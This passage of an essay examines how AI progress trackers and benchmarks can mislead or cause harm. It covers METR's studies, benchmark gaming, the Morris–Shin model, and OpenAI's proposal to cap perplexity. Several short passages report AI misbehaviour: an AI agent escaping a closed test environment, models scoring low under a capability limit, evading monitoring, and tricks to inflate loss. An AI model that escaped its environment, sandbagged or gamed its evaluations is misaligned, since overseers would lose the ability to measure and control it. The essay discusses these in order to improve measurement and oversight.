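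People also go beyond the evidence when they treat success in mathematics as proof of general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI didn't say how its system worked or how often it failed. He thinks the system could be a step towards AGI, or a clever use of proof checking that won't help in other fields. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not whether the system that produced it would succeed outside mathematics.

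### When trackers count attention

Some tracking measures interest in AI rather than AI itself. The first AI Index, in 2017, had a large section on "volume of activity", which counted papers, students on AI courses, start-ups, investment and job advertisements. It also combined papers, course enrolment and investment into an "AI Vibrancy" score, which could have doubled in a year when no AI system improved.

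Figures on student demand, lending and investment in AI are useful for some decisions. A university needs to know how many students want to study AI, and a finance ministry needs to know how much its banks have lent to data centres. But these figures can't show whether excitement about AI is justified, because the excitement itself raises them. If investors put money into AI because investment is at a record high, they push the total higher still.

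Paper counts are becoming even harder to interpret now that AI can write papers. OpenAI's October release would add 722 to a count of mathematics manuscripts, whether or not anybody read them. Counting the results that other researchers had used in their own work would take longer but would be a better measure of value.

Company reports on adoption have a different weakness, which is that the company sells the products it reports on. In January 2026 OpenAI published a report on how countries could end the "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. The gap is real, and OpenAI can measure use of its own products better than anyone else. But the word "overhang" treats low use as a problem to be solved by using more AI.

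A report that recommends more use of AI can miss the reasons people stopped using it. Many of the British GPs who had stopped using AI scribes blamed legal liability or a lack of support from their practice. A chart of unused capability would make all of them look as if they had yet to catch up. A health ministry would want to know that some had tried the tool and had good reasons to stop. The report should at least include how many people gave up and why.

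Companies also publish impressive figures about their own work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated what this would mean for research output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa's models all suggested that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but only if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If AI needed twice as many lines for the same task, the real increase in code would be fourfold. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

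### When tracking deflates hype

The main reply to the critics is that without independent figures, the public would have only company figures. The critics also depend on measurement. Naam needed data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart were too optimistic. Gebru and Bender want policymakers to rely on independent experts, and Gebru co-wrote the Gender Shades study, which tested commercial face analysis systems.

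METR has itself produced one of the best-known results against AI hype. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it.

Sceptics treated the study as proof that AI coding was mostly hype, according to the Times article. The study couldn't show that, because its programmers already knew their projects very well and used early-2025 tools. METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reports the results as changes in working time (METR, 2026).

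| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR doesn't trust the new figures. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

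Missing tasks can easily make a study understate AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the programmer keeps two of the four helpful tasks out of the study, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. METR thinks that AI probably sped people up by early 2026 and that its own estimates are too low, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

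Posts and press coverage dropped those caveats as well, so a result that had reduced hype helped to increase it again within a year. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) corrects posts that claimed the new study had found an 18% productivity boost. The Times article reported that METR now estimated a speed-up of about 20%. That is close to the figure for the ten returning programmers, but METR had said its data were unreliable and had found a much smaller effect among the other 47.

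The study showed that self-reported time savings can be badly wrong, which is a useful warning for anyone reading a survey of AI users. It is less clear that the study made people more realistic. Sceptics and enthusiasts each seem to have picked the version of it that suited them, and nobody appears to have measured what either group believed before and after it came out.

### Which remedies work

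Clear labels are the simplest remedy. In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a chart of steeply rising bars with the comment "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Novak (2026) points out in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means* that the chart had dates along the bottom but no vertical axis, so readers couldn't tell whether it showed spending, capability or something else. Trackers should be able to do better than that, but labels don't always work. METR's announcement in May stated the 50% success rate, as Marcus noted, and many people still overlooked it.

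The wording of an announcement probably matters more than an explanation published later. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the health studies they described and the resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated a claim about cause and effect, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the difference, and it concerned health rather than AI, but it suggests that Kwa was a little too pessimistic about the hype machine. The qualifiers "half the time" and "software tasks" are more likely to be repeated if a tracker puts them in its headline rather than in a list of questions and answers.

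Publishing a range seems to reduce trust less than researchers sometimes fear. Experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), including one on the BBC News website, found that a numerical range made people see a figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in it. It is harder to get others to repeat the range than to keep their trust. METR could have announced Opus 4.5's horizon as "between two and 20 hours" and given the middle estimate only in the details. It has since stopped giving precise figures above 16 hours, although people who repeat "at least 16 hours" soon shorten it to "16 hours".

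Many AI announcements would be easier to judge if developers also published their systems' failures. OpenAI reported solutions to 372 mathematical problems but not how many its system had attempted. The 372 would be about three-quarters of the total if it attempted 500, and less than 1% if it attempted 50,000. Either would be a remarkable achievement, but a mathematics institute deciding whether to buy such a system would want to know the success rate.

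Some evidence from psychology suggests that publication rules can make failures more visible. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 44% of studies that journals had agreed to publish before anyone knew the results. In a small example from AI, METR's November update reported the weak results on judgment along with the longer time horizons, and at least one headline mentioned both.

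Using several measures can expose a misleading one. Marcus points out that Mythos, whose result on METR's graph alarmed people, was not far above the trend on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. But more measures also give people more figures to choose from. If each of 20 independent measures had a 5% chance of showing a big jump by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. That jump would probably become the headline. Trackers can reduce this risk by naming their main measures before they see the results.

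Independent funding matters because sponsors can influence research without falsifying anything. A Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies paid for by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions than other studies. Philanthropies provide most of METR's funding. According to the Times article, METR takes no money from the large AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them. Charitable donors who fear AI might also prefer alarming results, but METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down is some evidence that it doesn't choose what to publish based on such preferences.

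An evaluator also needs the right to publish what it finds. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing evidence mattered. METR told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind the main conclusions, and that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Disclosing the redactions is better than hiding them, but readers still can't check the estimate that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed.

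Naam calls the redactions "irresponsible" for a company that says such an acceleration is close. Anthropic told METR that they were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair concern for details of training methods, but outsiders can't easily judge how much of the missing evidence was of that kind. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation without publishing the secrets.

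## How accurate public figures can still cause harm

Even if METR could publish all its evidence, an accurate figure could still cause harm. People may give it too much weight because they know everyone else has seen it. Developers may train their systems to do well on the test that produced it. A correct forecast can also help cause what it predicts, and a correct ranking can lead companies or countries to take more risks.

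### When everybody sees the same figure

Suppose investors are estimating how much money AI will save call centres. Each has some private information, such as conversations with a few managers, and all have read the same public figure. They want to be right, but an investor who may have to sell shares next month also cares what other investors will think by then, and so benefits from having an estimate close to theirs.

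The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model of this situation. Each person tries to keep the following total small:

(1 − *r*) × (distance from the truth)² + *r* × (distance from other people's estimates)²

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much matching other people matters. The *precision* of a piece of information is 1 divided by its average squared error. If the public figure has precision *a* and each person's private information has precision *b*, the weight that people give the public figure is

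*a* / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))

When *a* and *b* are both 1, someone who cares only about accuracy gives the public figure a weight of 50%. With *r* = 0.75, the weight rises to 80%.

The weight goes up because the public figure is also a clue to what everyone else thinks. If the other investors gave it a weight of 50%, an investor who wanted to match them would do best by giving it about 69%. But if they all did that, the best weight would be about 76%, and the weight keeps rising this way until it settles at 80%. All the investors are then more exposed to any error in the figure, even though none of them has misunderstood or exaggerated it.

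Matching helps one investor at the expense of another, so Morris and Shin leave it out when they measure the effect on society. They count only the average squared distance from the truth, which is

(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)²) / (*a* + *b*(1 − *r*))²

Without the public figure, the loss is 1/*b*. The table uses *a* = 1 and *r* = 0.75.

| Private precision (*b*) | Loss without the figure | Loss if people cared only about accuracy | Loss when they also want to match |
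|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 0.133 |

In the last row, people give the figure a weight of 29% when they should give it 9%. They end up further from the truth than if nobody had published it.

The economist Lars Svensson (2005; in print 2006) replied that such cases are rare. In the model, making a public figure more precise does harm only when *b*/*a*, the precision of private information relative to the public figure, is greater than 1/((1 − *r*)(2*r* − 1)). This threshold is lowest at *r* = 0.75, where it equals 8. Private information therefore has to be more than eight times as precise as the public figure, which means its typical error has to be almost three times smaller. Svensson concluded that the model actually supports transparency. Morris, Shin and Tong responded that his comment was important and opened a debate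 about how much the effect matters in practice.

Svensson's limit of eight applies to improving a figure that people already use. Publishing a new figure can do harm at a lower ratio. When *r* = 0.75, any ratio above two is enough. In the last row of the table, the public figure would have to become five times as precise before publishing it did no net harm. A tracker with a small, rough survey should probably worry more about overreaction than a national statistics office.

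### Are AI investors in that position?

METR's time horizon estimates have historically been off by about a factor of two. An investor with information eight times as precise would know an AI model's true time horizon to within about 28%. People inside an AI company might know their own model's time horizon that precisely, but a pension fund almost certainly doesn't.

Investors may know far more about a particular business than any general AI chart shows. Somebody who has read a software firm's contracts knows when its customers could leave and what leaving would cost them. If everyone sells the firm's shares because of a general figure about AI, that private knowledge has less influence on the price.

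Something like this may have happened in February 2026. On Sunday the 22nd, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" with Alap Shah. The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% (Lichtenberg, 2026).

On Monday the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, IBM lost nearly 13% and the delivery company DoorDash lost 6.6%, according to Linas's *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, blamed the essay for most of the selling, even though it clearly stated that it wasn't a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that a work of fiction may have "partly caused" the fall.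 Investors were already nervous about AI, so some might have sold anyway.

An investor who thought the scenario was absurd could still have had a good reason to sell, because sixteen million people had read the essay on X and some of them would presumably sell. This fits the model well, since the essay was famous but contained very little information. Investors' private knowledge could easily have been ten times as precise as the essay.

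However, Citrini's essay was a story rather than a measurement, so it is a poor example of harm from accurate tracking. Regular figures on layoffs and on how much work AI was doing would have given investors something better to react to. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal of the essay within days.

The desire to match other people's choices is also stronger in some groups than in others. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show that this desire makes people respond more to public information and makes their total activity more volatile. A student choosing a career may instead gain by choosing differently from others. If a forecast scares most students away from accounting, the few who still train as accountants may be better paid. The same AI figure could therefore cause more overreaction among investors who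 want to match each other than among students.

A publisher could respond by making its figures vaguer. Morris and Shin expected this, in a passage that Monck (2007) quotes in *Public information in financial markets*. In 2008 the economists Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann found that, in the same model, it is better to publish the most precise figure available but sometimes let only part of the market see it.

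In a real market, the people who saw a figure first could profit at everyone else's expense. Citrini's founder said he would never have released the essay for free if he had known its effect, according to *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026). Charging for it might have reduced the panic, but paying clients would have had the first chance to sell. Statistical offices usually release market-sensitive figures to everyone at once, at a pre-announced time. AI trackers could do the same with almost no loss of trust, although this would not reduce the weight people give the figures.

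The case for secrecy is stronger when the publisher can itself act on the information. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) adds a central bank with its own policy tools to Morris and Shin's model, which considerably strengthens the original conclusion. Most AI trackers have no such tools. METR, for example, can't retrain call-centre workers or change interest rates, so its findings are useful only if it shares them.

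### When a test becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that wants higher exam results can teach the subject better, or it can spend the year on old exam papers, which is usually easier.

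AI developers can do the equivalent in several ways. They can train a model on exercises that resemble a published test. The test's questions and answers may also end up in the training data, sometimes by accident, because people post them online. Or a company can test many versions of a model and announce only the best score. If each score had a typical error of two points, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about four points too high by luck.

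In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. It came second. The version that Meta released to the public was later ranked 32nd. Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. All the votes were real, but a customer who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have got a different model from the one people voted for.

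Mistakes in a test can help reveal cheating. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a once popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%, because a higher score would require giving the same wrong answers as the key. A score of 98% would suggest that the model had memorized the key.

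A more reliable remedy is to keep some questions secret. Suppose a test has 200 published questions and 200 hidden ones of the same difficulty, and a model gets 85% on the first set and 70% on the second. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so the 70% is the figure to use. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did something similar by writing new problems to match a popular test of school-level mathematics. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the most advanced ones did about as well as on the old test, which suggests their high scores there were mostly genuine.

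When test questions are secret, people have to trust whoever keeps them. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, was supposed to be safe from gaming because most of its problems were private. In January 2025 Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. OpenAI may not have cheated, but outsiders had no way to check.

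Testers can also rotate the questions. That limits how long a developer can prepare for any one set, but it makes trends harder to follow, as happened when METR changed its tasks in January. Replacing only a quarter of the tasks each year would reduce this problem, especially if testers also ran some older models on the new tasks. Testers could also ask questions that nobody can answer yet, such as what will happen next month or how to solve an open problem in mathematics. Those answers can't leak, though testers may have to wait a long time to mark them.

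### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Goodhart's law matters even more when a measurement decides what a company may build. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become compared with people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

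They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* pieces that actually came next, its log-perplexity, also called its *loss*, is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

The perplexity is *e* raised to that power, and a lower value is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

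OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days earlier. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only use the intelligence a model gains in *pretraining*, when it is trained to predict huge amounts of data. Better prediction should therefore be a good sign of broader progress.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

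In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR employee, speaking personally, prefers limiting perplexity to limiting computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Cotra calls perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. But the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in the same post that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. That makes it hard to know where a safe limit would be.

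Altman and Brockman didn't suggest a number for their proposed limits on AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that they named no inspector or penalty. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, although no company can break the limit until it has a number.

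Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss "an excellent research tool" because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

The first is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

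Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a company could make its model always give a 10% probability to a meaningless symbol. Every other probability would shrink by a tenth, and the loss would rise by about 0.105, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company could then remove the symbol whenever anyone used the model. An inspector would probably notice this crude trick, but there may be subtler ones.

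The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Vladimir Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* supports the first objection. Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's combined index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. If closed models behave the same way, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most. The slowdown could be smaller, since companies would presumably move staff and computers to the other kinds of training.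 Ivanov notes that slowing progress by half may still be better than doing nothing, or even the right amount.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's general ability, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Four measures are harder to manipulate than one. But under any limit, a company that wanted to keep going would benefit from a low score, so outside testers would have to try hard to get the best performance out of each model, which is almost the opposite of guarding against inflated scores.

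Perplexity would also need independent testing. Companies divide text into pieces in different ways, so their published figures aren't directly comparable. Ivanov adjusted for this and used only text from after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorized it. An inspector could do the same with a secret collection of new text, but would need access to models that companies haven't released.

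### When an accurate forecast is partly its own cause

Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) use the term *performative prediction* for a prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. Suppose 20% of firms would adopt AI next year if nobody published a forecast, but each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point to actual adoption because managers don't want to fall behind competitors.

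A forecast of 20% then leads to adoption of 30%. The next year, the forecasters correct their mistake and predict 30%, but adoption reaches 35%. If they keep correcting, the forecast and adoption both approach 40%. At 40% the forecast is exactly right, but it causes half of the adoption. Its accuracy doesn't show that the firms that adopted AI because of it needed AI.

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the conditions it creates. They proved that repeatedly correcting a prediction leads to a stable one if the outcome responds weakly enough to the prediction and some technical conditions hold. In the example, if each point of forecast added more than one point of adoption, each upward correction would raise adoption and require a still higher forecast, until nearly every firm used AI.

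Researchers could measure this influence by sending a forecast of 30% adoption to 500 randomly chosen firms and nothing to another 500. If 35% of the first group and 20% of the second then adopted AI, the forecast would have raised adoption by about 15 percentage points. The second group would have to wait for information it might have found useful, and some of its managers would probably hear the forecast anyway. But the experiment could show whether a forecast mainly informs firms or pushes them to adopt AI sooner.

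A forecaster who does this every year would learn how to influence the result. A health ministry could use that knowledge to get more clinics to install a tested scribe. But a company that sells scribes would be tempted to publish whichever forecast brought in the most customers, then point to the forecast's accuracy.

### How rankings can intensify a race

Companies and governments also change their plans when a published table shows them behind a rival. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous, whether or not one was taking place. Countries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety, cooperate less and treat each other's research as a threat. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would prefer people to describe AI as a project that could benefit everyone.

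A ranking makes this kind of talk easier, because somebody has to come second even when the gap is too small to matter. AI companies competing for the top place on METR's graph face more pressure the closer they are to each other. Suppose safety testing takes two months. A leader who learns that its nearest rival is three months behind can finish the tests and still release first. If the rival is only one month behind, the leader can't finish the tests without risking its lead.

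In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described a mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. In the model, the danger increased as teams knew more about each other's capabilities and their own. The model assumes that the first team to finish gains an enormous advantage, so it applies poorly to most AI products, for which several companies can find customers. It is more relevant to governments that expect AI to decide the balance of military power.

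Accurate information can also calm a rivalry. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Better intelligence, including satellite photographs, showed that this "missile gap" didn't exist, and in September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers. The United States still continued its build-up, deploying about 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

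The perplexity proposal could both speed up AI development and help companies slow down. Pachocki accepts that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and some may respond by speeding up. But shared limits are meant to let a careful company slow down without falling behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

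Publication can also start a more useful kind of competition. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its perplexity figures, as OpenAI had done, and Kaplan published them four days later. Kaplan says Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, so OpenAI's release at least encouraged Anthropic's. A table comparing companies' safeguards might create similar pressure.

Trackers can reduce the pressure by publishing whether each model meets a safety standard instead of ranking the models. They could also group models whose scores are too close to distinguish. This would reduce trust only slightly if the full scores were available on request, though a journalist could use those scores to rebuild the ranking in a few minutes.

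### Delaying or restricting publication

Some information is too dangerous to publish immediately, and people who find software flaws already have a routine for delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for these flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Because the deadline is the same for everyone, the maker has a reason to hurry and outsiders have less reason to suspect a cover-up.

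AI testers could follow this routine when a model finds a way into hospital software. They could publish the model's success rate at once but share the steps of the attack only with the people repairing the software. Delaying the success rate as well would leave the public with outdated information about AI capabilities, because the leading time horizon grows by nearly 80% in 90 days at METR's November pace.

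Sharing results only with officials avoids that delay for the government but leaves out hospitals, local councils and small firms, which also have to prepare. The results may also leak, and people who learn that a government knew about a danger for months may distrust its next reassuring announcement, even if it withholds nothing.

A tester can reduce the suspicion by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of a report or set of test questions before withholding it. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and changing even one letter of the file would produce a different code. When the tester releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the file. This would prove that the tester had not rewritten its findings after publishing the hash, but not that it had run a good test.
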